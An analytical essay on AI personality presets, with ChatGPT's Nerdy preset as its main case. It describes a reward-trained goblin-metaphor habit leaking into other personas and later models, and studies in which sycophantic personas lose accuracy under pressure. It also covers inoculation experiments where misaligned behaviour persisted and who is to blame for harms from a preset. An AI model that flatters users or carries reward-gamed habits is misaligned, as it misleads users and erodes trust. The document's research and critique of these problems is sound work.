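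OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the habit was spreading, the investigators tracked the two words during training in samples with and without the prompt. Mentions rose together in both sets, by nearly the same proportion. This is the most direct evidence of leakage in the case.

A similar proportional rise doesn't mean the words became equally common with and without the prompt. If mentions went from 10 to 40 per thousand answers with the prompt, and from 0.1 to 0.4 without it, both rates would have quadrupled, but the second would still be very low.

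The chart of real use shows a much less even pattern. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose about fortyfold under Nerdy but less than fourfold under Friendly. The two measurements may differ because one follows a model during training and the other compares two released models that differ in many ways. Still, the leakage users encountered was probably smaller than the training result alone suggests.

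### How the habit reached GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy preset, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which one model's answers become training material for the next.

Suppose a model with the Nerdy prompt calls a formatting error a "little goblin" and the answer scores well. The model learns to write more answers like it. OpenAI then uses some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model trained on them learns to use the word too. If the Nerdy prompt has been removed from the examples, nothing in them links the word to that preset, so the model uses it more freely. Its own answers can then carry the habit into later training. OpenAI says that preference data, a record of which answers are better, can spread a habit in the same way.

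The investigators found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. They also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. These findings show that the loop could have operated, but not how much of the increase it caused. GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the problem, so the faulty reward may also have affected the model directly.

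Some evidence comes from outside the company. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, a service for comparing AI models, which plotted the use of creature words by successive GPT models in its own traffic. Arena said the phenomenon was real and that it had not told the models not to mention creatures.

The essay's author then spent about an hour trying to prompt mentions of goblins and mostly failed. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times when asked for a creature starting with G, and ten openings to a conversation about fantasy produced no goblins either. The author took this as evidence that the habit did not come from training on human feedback, although OpenAI soon traced it to a reward signal.

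Most of these tests asked for a single word, but the habit appeared mainly in metaphors, which need a longer answer. A developer who relied on similar tests before release could easily have missed it. One commenter had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour. In one conversation, after the commenter said they liked goblins and tiny hats, the model mentioned them every other turn. The creatures again appeared alongside a playful manner, this time without the Nerdy preset.

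### The repairs and their critics

OpenAI withdrew Nerdy on 17 March 2026, 12 days after it launched GPT-5.4. In its release note, OpenAI said it did this "to simplify options and improve response quality" and did not mention goblins. This reason is compatible with the later explanation, but users had to wait six weeks to learn what had gone wrong.

OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out training data containing the creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex telling the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The Decoder called this a workaround. The instruction appeared twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades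 OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026).

Goblin mentions fell after Nerdy was removed, as they would have even if the model hadn't changed. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. The drop is good evidence that the Nerdy prompt had been bringing out the habit, but not that the model had lost it.

Laird called the Codex instruction a "band aid solution" that did not address the root cause. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay connecting the case to older arguments about AI systems pursuing the wrong goal, described the fix as "asking the model nicely not to do it".

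The critics are right about the instruction. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it, for people who want to "let the creatures run free", so the company evidently expected the habit to remain. But the critics leave out the changes to training, which addressed the cause, at least for later models. An instruction is also a reasonable stopgap when a model has already learned a habit and retraining would take time.

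The instruction did not work for everyone. Seven weeks after Nerdy's withdrawal, TidBITS published an article describing a long ChatGPT conversation about a presentation. ChatGPT's answers included "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin" and several references to file-format goblins. The writer then added "And don't mention goblins!" to their custom instructions. This is one person's experience, but it shows that the effects of a preset's training can remain after its withdrawal, and that users may use one setting to suppress the effects of another.

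A stronger criticism is that filtering out particular words fixes only this habit. OpenAI can still reward a style under one preset, train a shared model on the result and use that model's answers to train the next one. The company says the investigation gave its researchers new tools for auditing behaviour and fixing problems at their root, which may help with the next case. A search found no figures on how often models after GPT-5.5 mention goblins, so it is unclear how well the changes to training worked.

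### Whether worse habits could spread

The Nerdy case shows that adding a preset can make the shared model less stable, even for people who never select a preset. It doesn't show how often this happens or whether harmful traits spread as easily as a favourite word. OpenAI had no particular reason to train its models not to mention goblins, but it does train them against sycophancy and dangerous answers. That training might stop a harmful habit from spreading, or at least weaken it.

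On the other hand, a harmful habit might be harder to notice. *The goblins are the paperclips* argues that leakage is probably much more common than the known cases, because most leaks won't involve a single searchable noun. A preset might instead change how confident the model sounds or which side of a question it presents first. This is plausible, but one discovered leak isn't enough to estimate how many others there are.

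Experiments offer more direct evidence that harmful behaviour can appear outside the setting in which a model learned it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers used a special marker to try to confine what a model learned from examples of risky advice. They then gave the model prompts that resembled the training prompt, such as a statement that it was "in quarantine mode". Every such prompt increased misaligned behaviour, and the researchers concluded that the model could produce the behaviour without the marker. Mentions of goblins increased in a similar way under Quirky, though the risky advice was much more serious.

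*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) measured how much of a trait appeared when the model received no label. This leakage depended on the training method and sometimes on the label. In one model trained on programming tasks, the leakage score varied threefold across four labels, from 0.044 to 0.137. Small choices in how a developer labels a preset could therefore affect how much of it leaks. In both experiments, the researchers deliberately trained models on bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often ordinary preset training would cause harm.

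The second experiment also suggests a way to find leaks that a word search would miss. The researchers measured how far each model's activations had moved towards recklessness when no label was present. Methods that shifted the activations further also tended to leak more, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.94 across six combinations of model and task. A developer could take a similar measurement before and after training a preset.

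Sycophancy is the most obvious trait to check, because there is evidence that warm models agree more readily with users' mistakes. If a reward for the Friendly preset also favoured agreement, the default persona might become more sycophantic even if its own instructions didn't change. OpenAI could test for this as it tested for goblins, by tracking how often the model agrees with false statements throughout training, with and without the Friendly prompt.

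## Studies of which personalities users prefer and what choosing does

A menu of personalities can make an assistant's answers more accurate only if people choose the more accurate ones. Several recent experiments help predict whether they would. In most of them, researchers assigned the personality, so the results show how people react to it, not whether they would have chosen it. A few studies let people set the personality themselves but measured trust, satisfaction or attachment rather than accuracy.

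### Accuracy under pressure and users' approval

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain of Duke University tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, three of which had personas set by system prompts. They instructed the objective persona to be respectful, put accuracy ahead of agreement, and keep its answer unless the user gave a good reason to change it. They instructed the soft-sycophantic persona to be supportive and criticize very gently, and the hard-sycophantic persona to agree with the user even when that made its answers less accurate. The baseline had no persona prompt, so it represented a default persona.

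Naveed and Fain first ran all four through published tests:

| Result, in % | Objective | Baseline | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the user's assumptions without question | 20.3 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 71.6 |
| Sided with both parties to the same conflict | 19.4 | 24.6 | 40.7 | 62.7 |
| General knowledge, with no pressure | 53.0 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Final accuracy after repeated pressure | 81.9 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 8.7 |

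The last row shows results from a test in which the model answered questions about common misconceptions while a user kept arguing for another answer. The four versions scored very differently on this test but almost the same on general knowledge. The warm models in the Nature study had also kept their scores on standard knowledge tests.

The baseline was already quite sycophantic. On one set of two-answer questions, it sided with the user 71.7% of the time, where a neutral model would average 50%. When users said they really liked a piece of work, its feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that had a clear result, compared with 90.4% for the hard-sycophantic persona and 65.2% for the objective persona.

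The researchers then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each one of the four personas. Participants discussed three proposals with their persona: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Afterwards they rated it on five-point scales. The objective persona averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic one. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline.

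Most of the other comparisons showed no significant difference. Neither sycophantic persona did better than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, whichever persona they had, and the conversations were about equally long. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the baseline, but the overall test of this difference narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

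In a separate study, 198 people each wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They got feedback from their assigned persona at least twice and revised their drafts. People with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, and those with the soft-sycophantic persona about seven. Emails improved under every persona, by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale scored by an automated grader, and their final quality did not differ significantly between personas. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

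These results give a developer little reason to offer a flattering preset, since the sycophantic prompts greatly reduced accuracy under pressure and won no extra approval. They also suggest that an accurate preset could be unpopular. But the discussions were about matters of opinion, so participants saw the objective persona disagree without seeing it help them avoid a factual mistake. The study measured accuracy on a different task, so it can't show that people prefer wrong answers. Someone who chooses a preset like Candid also expects some disagreement, and might rate it higher than someone who got it by chance.

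### Agreement, manner and return visits

The sycophantic prompts changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so it is unclear whether participants missed the tone or the agreement in the objective persona. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) varied personality and opinion separately in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. They had 1,000 people in the UK discuss a contested topic, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich, with a version of GPT-5. The system prompt made the model either extroverted or introverted, and either for or against the proposal. Participants had already answered questionnaires about their own personality and opinions.

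People rated a model as more competent, trustworthy, warm and satisfying when it shared their opinion, but not when it shared their personality. Introverts and extroverts liked the extroverted model equally well, but introverts rated the introverted model lower than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have struggled to keep a conversation going with a partner that was also reserved.

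The experiment covered only one personality trait, but it supports the idea that users approve of agreement itself. This is a problem for judging presets by user ratings, because if a preset meant to change only the tone also made the model agree more, that fault might raise its ratings. The result for introverts modestly supports letting people choose, because a company that matched personalities to users automatically could easily get the match wrong.

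Participants also misjudged the model's influence on them. They found it more persuasive when it agreed with them, but changed their opinions more when it disagreed. Users may be equally unreliable at judging which preset improves their thinking.

A persona can also affect how much people use an assistant. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, ran a field experiment with 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a chatbot platform based in Singapore. For 18 days, about half talked to a warm, empathetic persona and the rest to a concise, neutral one, both running on the same model. The warm persona increased exchanges with the chatbot by 24.2% and sessions by 8.1%. Users given the warm persona also created 12.3% more files, such as images and reports, so some of the additional conversation was productive.

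The warm persona's effect depended on why people had come. Among users whose first message was social, it lengthened the first session without significantly increasing what they produced, and the number of later sessions rose by 49.4%. Among users who started with a task, it made no significant difference to the first session. Li and colleagues did not report whether the answers were accurate. A company that chose its default persona by counting return visits would probably pick the warm one, regardless of its error rate.

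### An illustration of how the menu affects accuracy

Naveed and Fain did not offer their participants a menu, but their accuracy figures can be used to illustrate what one could do. The following calculation is not a finding. It assumes that every user puts the model under the same pressure as in the test, and that everyone who makes no choice gets the default.

| Default | Users who choose something else | Average accuracy |
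|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 59.6% |
| Baseline | 10% choose objective | 61.8% |
| Baseline | 10% choose objective, 10% soft-sycophantic | 60.3% |
| Baseline | 10% choose objective, 10% hard-sycophantic | 56.7% |
| Objective | 10% choose baseline | 79.7% |

The second row is the sum of 10% of 81.9 and 90% of 59.6. The average rises by about two points when 10% of users choose the objective persona. If another 10% choose the hard-sycophantic persona, the average falls below its level without a menu. Switching from the baseline to the objective persona raises a user's score by 22.3 points, while switching to the hard-sycophantic persona lowers it by 50.9, so one user who picks the hard-sycophantic persona cancels the gains from more than two who pick the objective one.

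Whether choice helps or harms accuracy therefore depends on which presets the developer offers. No major company is likely to offer anything like the hard-sycophantic persona on purpose. The soft-sycophantic persona is a more realistic danger, because its instructions to be supportive and avoid direct criticism could plausibly end up in a carelessly written friendly preset.

The default matters more than any of the additions. Making the objective persona the default would raise average accuracy by about 20 points even if a tenth of users switched away from it, though users might be less satisfied.

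Real users would not divide so evenly. People who want agreement may also argue most with the assistant, in which case a flattering option would do more harm than the table shows. People who choose the objective persona may already check their facts, in which case they would gain less from it.

### How many people leave the default

The share of users who change the default varies widely between products. Bing's share was probably unusually high. About 30% of its users were on Creative or Precise in late 2023, according to figures in Search Engine Roundtable. Bing showed the choice on its main screen. Balanced, the default, was also the fastest style, and Parakhin thought its popularity was "more about people valuing speed more than many realize", according to MSPoweruser. Some users who stayed with Balanced may therefore have preferred it.

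A search found no figure for how many people use any of ChatGPT's presets. The closest is Nerdy's 2.5% share of responses, which covers only one of the eight options.

Figures on model choice in ChatGPT suggest that many people don't use such menus. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed that the share of free users who used reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025) took the earlier figures as a sign that few people had used the old model picker to get a better model. Choosing a model is only an analogy for choosing a tone, but the benefit of a more capable model should be easier to notice than the benefit of a different tone.

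When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that by January 2026 only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates how many people might have wanted it, since OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) pointed out.

Some users go further and write their own settings. For *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) screened people in the US and UK who had experience with social AI. Of the 1,071 who answered, 213 (about 20%) said they had customized an AI in a lasting way, for instance with custom instructions. The share is only a rough guide to how common customization is, because the question was meant to recruit participants. The researchers later removed 16 of the 213 for apparently misunderstanding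 what customization meant.

Based on these figures, anywhere from a few percent to about a third of users might switch from the default, depending on how visible the choice is and what it offers. In every case with a figure, most people keep the default, so a fault in it still affects more users than the presets can protect.

### What people do with the controls

Users who do change the settings often want different personalities for different tasks. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 with sliders for eight traits, including decency, vibrancy and subservience. Participants talked through a stressful deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich and a difficult team project. They set all eight sliders before each conversation and could then adjust one slider after every exchange.

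Most people wanted a helpful chatbot in all three conversations, but their other settings varied with the task. For the nightmare, the largest group ended with a thoughtful, engaging and helpful personality. For the team project, the largest group mainly wanted the chatbot to be helpful and decent. People also disagreed within the deadline conversation, where 46.7% ended with a lively, supportive partner and 38.3% with a calm assistant that was low on most traits except helpfulness.

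This partly supports OpenAI's case for a menu, since one default could not have suited both groups. It also supports the finding in Simo's essay that people want an assistant to adapt to the conversation. In the conversation about the nightmare, 63.3% of participants moved traits up and down in response to what the chatbot had just written, which suggests that they hadn't known in advance exactly what they wanted. Seven participants asked for ready-made personalities to choose from.

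Participants' trust in the chatbot averaged 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.57 for their trust in automation generally before the study. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues concluded that using the system had increased trust. The sliders may not have caused the difference, because the two questionnaires asked about different things and no group used the same chatbot with a fixed personality. GPT-4.1 may have just been better than the automation participants had in mind.

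Other studies of personal advice found similar variety. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), participants used ChatLab to create 118 distinct personas for emotional support chatbots, with each person making between one and 13. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) asked 148 students to rank three kinds of chatbot for help with a personal problem. Students with little trust in AI favoured an ordinary assistant such as ChatGPT, while those with more trust tended to prefer a warm companion. The students only imagined the conversation, but the pattern matters for safety because the people most drawn to a friendly persona may also be the least inclined to doubt it.

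Some people customize an assistant to make it more critical. Skjuve and colleagues analysed written answers from 169 people, most of whom had customized an OpenAI product. The most common motive, at 83%, was more useful practical help. About 40% wanted emotional support or companionship, 24% wanted something more trustworthy, and 19% wanted more pushback. If these shares held for AI users in general, about one person in 26 would have customized an assistant to challenge them. If the same share of users chose the objective persona in the illustration above, average accuracy would rise by less than one percentage point.

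One participant who wanted pushback complained that recent models praised everything they did, and that the AI was "quite resistant to my instructions" to stop. Another reported accuracy above 90% from a customized assistant. Several participants felt more confident in the answers because they had defined the AI's tone, values or sources themselves. Choosing the sources could make answers more accurate, but having set the tone is a poor reason to trust them. The study relied on participants' accounts of their own assistants and did not check any answers.

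### Getting the option one wanted

People may also rate an assistant more highly because they asked for it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a human stranger or a chatbot (GPT-4o in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other). The researchers then assigned each participant a partner at random, told them which one they had, and gave them five minutes to talk.

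The final analysis covered 944 people. Among those who talked to the AI, people who had asked for it reported more empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction than people who had asked for a human. An automated assessment found no difference in how empathetic the AI's messages to the two groups were. Among those who talked to a human, getting their choice made no significant difference.

The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a survey of satisfied users, but it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing. The people who asked for the AI already had a higher opinion of it, particularly as a partner that wouldn't judge them, and they might have enjoyed the conversation just as much without being offered a choice. The experiments do show that people can rate equally empathetic replies differently depending on what they wanted beforehand. High ratings from people who picked the Friendly preset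 would therefore be weak evidence that its replies were better.

A longer trial, run with OpenAI, examined how using a chatbot changes people's preferences. The 981 people in the analysis talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked, and did not offer a choice of partner. When asked whom they would choose to discuss personal issues with, people could name both an AI and a human. Over the month, the share naming an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share naming a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points in the personal-topic group and 9.5 points in the group free to pick any topic, but hardly changed in the non-personal group.

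If the same thing happens with personalities, people may come to prefer whichever one they have been using. Eder and colleagues similarly suggest that users may like extroverted assistants because they are used to them. A default personality that most users keep might then be popular partly because it was the default.

Both results apply to presets only by analogy. Friendly and Efficient are far more alike than a chatbot and a stranger, so getting the wrong one should matter less. The trial also recorded whom people said they would choose, not whom they later turned to. To measure the effect of choosing a preset, a developer could ask users which one they want, then give some users that preset, some a different one, and some the default. The developer could then compare the accuracy of the replies and the users' satisfaction across the groups.

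### Ownership and attachment

Customization can make an assistant feel like a possession or a companion. Many participants in the survey by Skjuve and colleagues described a sense of ownership, and some felt responsible for maintaining, refining or continuing to use what they had made. One compared the experience to "watching your children succeed at hobbies and school". Others felt neither ownership nor responsibility. One wrote that "beneath whatever shell I created, it's the same entity/system", and another made the AI colder to feel more in control.

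The survey can't show that customizing caused the attachment. It included only people who had customized an AI and relied on their own accounts of how doing so had affected their relationship with it. People who already felt close to an assistant may have been more willing to spend time shaping it. Participants had also done much more than pick from a menu, and about 70% had revised their settings after first finishing them. Selecting the Friendly preset once would probably create a weaker sense of ownership.

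People can become attached to a personality that they had no part in writing. Fortune (2026) estimated that GPT-4o may still have had about 100,000 daily users when OpenAI retired it in February 2026. Some of them felt that the newer model did not understand them in the same way. One wrote that other models could say "I love you" but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". OpenAI said that improvements including the Friendly preset and the warmth control had made the retirement possible, but for these users a warm tone on a different model evidently did not replace GPT-4o. They were a small group who had kept seeking out one model, so their reaction is weak evidence of how the average preset user would react.

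Skjuve and colleagues warn of "pseudo-autonomy", in which customization gives people an illusion of control over a system that a company still runs. The loss of GPT-4o and the disappearance of Bing's Precise style both fit that description.

Attachment may also change how people respond to mistakes. Skjuve and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Song and colleagues in which people who had customized an AI felt more ownership of it and forgave its failures more readily. If presets have even a weaker version of this effect, users who chose one could be more satisfied with their assistant and slower to complain about its errors, even though its answers were no more accurate. A company that saw complaints fall after introducing a menu of presets could then mistake its users' tolerance for an improvement in the model.

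## Arguments about who is responsible for a persona the user picked

People who forgive an assistant's mistakes because they customized it may also start to blame themselves for those mistakes. Sometimes they would be right, since users can't fairly complain about effects they chose, though they can complain about other faults. With a preset, it can be hard to tell which effects the user chose.

### The argument that choice transfers responsibility

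Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI made this argument outright when it announced its presets, but it is easy to construct:

1. The user selected the preset, and the harm would not have happened otherwise.
2. The user knew what the preset would do.
3. The user had reasonable alternatives.
4. The harm was part of what the user selected.

If all four premises are true, the user is answerable for the harm. That alone would not make the developer less answerable.

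The first three premises resemble a standard account of moral responsibility. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the political theorist Dennis Thompson holds people responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The fourth premise reflects Thompson's advice to describe the outcome precisely. For example, it is hard to blame any one person for all the damage from an oil spill, but easier to find out who skipped a safety precaution.

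A user who selects a preset can be one cause of a bad reply. For Thompson, whether people should single someone out as the cause depends partly on whether that person failed to do what others could expect of them. Choosing a personality from a menu is normal use of the product, so it is a weak reason to single out the user. Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done it, because everyone involved could use it and nobody would be responsible. That objection would apply to a developer who argued that, without a Cynical preset, people would have written their own sarcastic instructions.

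The second premise concerns knowledge. Users can read a preset's name, description and sample replies, but usually not its prompt, because OpenAI trains its models to keep the wording of system messages private by default. Thompson argues that ignorance is no excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. An executive can be responsible for an error they did not foresee if they should have known that errors of that kind were likely. This standard is stricter for developers than for users, because developers can run thousands of test conversations and have read, or should have read, the research on warmth and accuracy. OpenAI assures users that a personality only guides how ChatGPT communicates.

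ChatGPT users have alternatives, including the default, the other presets and their own instructions. But Thompson observes that officials who say they had no choice often mean that they did not choose the range of options. They are still responsible for choosing among the options they had. Similarly, a ChatGPT user can choose Efficient over Friendly, but can't choose a version of Friendly that makes fewer medical errors. The third premise is therefore true of tone but often false of reliability.

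### Three cases

The fourth premise depends on the harm, and the argument gives different results in three cases:

| | A Cynical user is mocked at a bad moment | A Friendly user gets false medical reassurance | A default user meets a habit trained for another preset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the user's selection help cause the harm? | Yes | Only if the default would have answered better | No |
| Could the user have foreseen it? | Teasing, but not cruelty | No | No |
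| Did the user have an alternative? | Yes | In tone only | Perhaps, but with no reason to look for one |
| Was the harm part of the selection? | Only if it was mild | No | The user selected nothing |

Suppose someone picks ChatGPT's Cynical preset because it makes fixing code more fun. Three months later, they tell ChatGPT that they have lost their job, and the reply begins with a joke at their expense. OpenAI describes Cynical as sarcastic and teasing, but also promises practical help "when it matters" and a tone that is not hostile. In OpenAI's sample reply to someone worried about an unanswered message, ChatGPT jokes that people ignore their own laundry for longer, but adds that the silence is no judgement on the user's worth. A user who gets a reply like that sample is getting what they chose, even if it hurts.

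The joke about the lost job is different because the user accepted teasing on the understanding that it would stop when something serious came up. They could have changed the setting first, but a person in distress is unlikely to think of that.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user still grieving for a father who died the previous year. One reply, which it labels a violation, tells the user to keep dwelling on the death or move on, and ends with "Your choice." A badly tuned Cynical preset might write something similar. If the context suggests that someone's life is in danger, the model must respond supportively whatever preset the user has selected. The user's choice of Cynical becomes a weaker excuse for the reply as the situation becomes more serious.

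In the second case, a user who has selected the Friendly preset asks why they get dizzy when they stand up. In OpenAI's model answer, the assistant explains the usual cause, mentions others such as dehydration, and advises seeing a doctor if the dizziness is severe or frequent. Suppose ChatGPT instead says there is nothing to worry about, and the user has a serious illness.

If ChatGPT would have given the same false reassurance under the default preset, choosing Friendly made no difference and the first premise fails. If only Friendly produced it, the preset changed the substance of the answer, which OpenAI said it would not do, and the fourth premise fails. Either way, choosing Friendly doesn't make the user responsible for the reassurance.

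OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT tells users to check important facts. That is reasonable advice, and a person who ignores worsening symptoms for weeks is partly responsible for the result. But the advice is the same under every preset, so this responsibility does not come from choosing Friendly.

The user would bear more of the responsibility if they had written "just tell me it's nothing", but OpenAI would still bear some. Its Model Spec rules out white lies by default. An explicit request might override that rule, but it can't override the separate rule on medical advice, which ranks above a user's instructions.

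The third case happened in a harmless form when goblin metaphors, encouraged by training for the Nerdy preset, reached users who had never selected it. The argument's first premise, that the user picked the persona, is false for these users unless keeping the default counts as a choice, and it is a weak one at most. Switching to the Efficient preset might have prevented the metaphors, but they had no reason to connect the metaphors with a setting.

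The people who picked Nerdy are not responsible for its style leaking into other users' chats. They asked for a playful mentor in their own chats, and OpenAI decided to reward that style while training a model that all users shared. The same would be true if a more harmful trait had leaked.

### The case for letting adults choose

The argument does hold when the user saw a description of the tone and ChatGPT used that tone in an ordinary conversation. There are good reasons to let people choose a tone.

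One argument for holding users partly responsible is based on respect for adults. A person who enjoys sarcasm should be able to have it without proving that it is good for them. OpenAI wants the model to roast users who ask for it in most cases, despite a default policy against abuse. The company also argues that training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean deciding moral questions for everybody. If people deserve to have their choices respected, they must also accept some responsibility for the results. It would be condescending to tell a user who picked the Cynical preset that they can't have meant to be teased.

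People differ too much for one persona to suit them all, as Jayasiriwardene and colleagues found in their slider experiment. A company that offers only one persona has still made a choice for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that even desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. Some users may reasonably prefer a different balance of these qualities.

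A named option is also more transparent than a default that changes in the background. OpenAI announced its January 2026 change to the default's system prompt in its release notes, but people who didn't read them could detect it only from the replies. Someone who selects Friendly at least knows they have asked for warmth, and critics know which option to test for flattery.

These reasons support offering presets more strongly than they support shifting blame to the user. A choice deserves respect as the user's own only if the user had accurate information about it, so a developer who appeals to choice has a duty to test each preset and describe it honestly. The appeal to variety is also limited, because people differ in how much comfort they want from an assistant, but few want false comfort. A named preset is also only partly transparent, since its prompt is usually private and the model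 behind it can change.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can be blamed for the failures of an automated system they barely controlled. She calls such a person a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

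One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, when the reactor was losing its coolant. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but the blame fell on them rather than on the control room's designers or the managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

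Someone who selects a preset also acts on incomplete information, though with far less at stake. They see the word "Friendly" but not the prompt, the test results or the effect of an old saved memory.

A 2015 Tesla proposal is a closer comparison. Elish reports that a car driving itself would have changed lanes only after the driver approved the change by clicking the turn signal. The software would have planned the manoeuvre, but the click would have made it easy to call the result the driver's decision. Picking a personality from a menu could likewise make it easy to call the persona's behaviour the user's decision.

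The way companies test their products can add to the problem. Elish explains that an aircraft's autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If a crash results from the way pilot and autopilot interact, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed. Similarly, if every ChatGPT preset and warmth setting passed when OpenAI tested them separately, but ChatGPT gave bad advice under one combination, the user who chose that combination might seem to be at fault.

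The comparison with accidents has limits because pilots and plant operators have professional duties to other people, whereas a chatbot user is often the person harmed. Moral crumple zones are also not inevitable. Elish contrasts these accidents with those involving the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians operating it could not see the software error. By the time the accidents became widely known, months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault.

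So far, the history of presets looks more like the Therac-25 case, because OpenAI blamed its own training for both the flattery and the goblins. Microsoft came closer to blaming users when it wrote that people could provoke Bing into strange replies, but it wrote this before it introduced the conversation styles.

Users may be more likely to blame themselves in private. Elish warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. They may not complain either. Someone hurt by a reply from the Cynical preset might decide they asked for it and not report it, so OpenAI would be slower to learn that the preset had a fault.

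### Too many people to blame

Blame can also be difficult to assign inside a company. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the "problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. The usual answers are to blame whoever is in charge or the whole group. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they had caused and whether they could have acted otherwise.

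To make a preset, people have to write the prompt, design the reward signal, select the training data, approve the launch and describe the preset on the help page. The goblin habit grew across several of these stages, although presumably nobody wanted it. If the user also counts as a decision-maker, the company can blame one more person, who knows less than any of the others about how the preset works.

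When the flattering update failed, OpenAI wrote "We fell short", accepting blame as a company without identifying who could have stopped the launch. Thompson criticises the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for similarly declining to blame individuals. The commission declined because it wanted to give a full account and draw lessons from it. Thompson finds this puzzling, since a full account would seem to include who was responsible.

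There are practical reasons for such restraint. One of the commission's leaders later said that newspapers would have written only about the names. Employees of an AI company might also report fewer faults if they expected public blame.

Thompson proposes that an organization put specific people in charge of watching for and correcting flaws in how it works, so that everyone knows in advance who must answer if they fail. This remedy does not depend on public blame. The people in charge need enough independence to resist pressure and enough inside knowledge to spot trouble. These needs conflict because the people who know an organization best often depend on it.

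For presets, this could mean giving one group responsibility for each personality. The group would see the test results after every update and could withdraw the preset even if users liked it. OpenAI moved toward this in May 2025, when it said personality problems could block a launch. Users lack both the knowledge and the power to do this job, so on Thompson's account they bear almost no responsibility for a preset's design. They are still responsible for what they do with the replies, such as forwarding a reply from the Cynical preset to a colleague.

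### What OpenAI lets users change

OpenAI's written rules divide control between the company and its users more precisely than the menu does. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec includes these:

| Rule for the model | Level of authority | Can a ChatGPT user change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not encourage self-harm, delusions or mania | Root | No |
| Give medical, legal and financial information, but not definitive professional advice | Developer | No |
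| Do not lie | User | Yes, with an explicit instruction |
| Do not be sycophantic | User | Yes, with an explicit instruction |
| Be supportive in conversations about mental health | User | Yes, with an explicit instruction |
| Express uncertainty | Guideline | Yes, even by implication |
| Be warm | Guideline | Yes, even by implication |

Users may therefore change the rule against sycophancy. By default, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and the model should give constructive criticism of the user's work. A user can set this default aside by explicitly asking for only praise. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in August 2026 and clarified how models should handle false premises, but its summary mentions no change to the level of the sycophancy rule.

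OpenAI intends customization to override only its guidelines, and its rule against sycophancy ranks one level above them. By that standard, a user who selects the Friendly preset has agreed to warmth but not to flattery, so OpenAI is at fault if Friendly flatters them. It is less clear what should happen when a user asks for constant praise in their custom instructions, which are both a form of customization and an explicit request.

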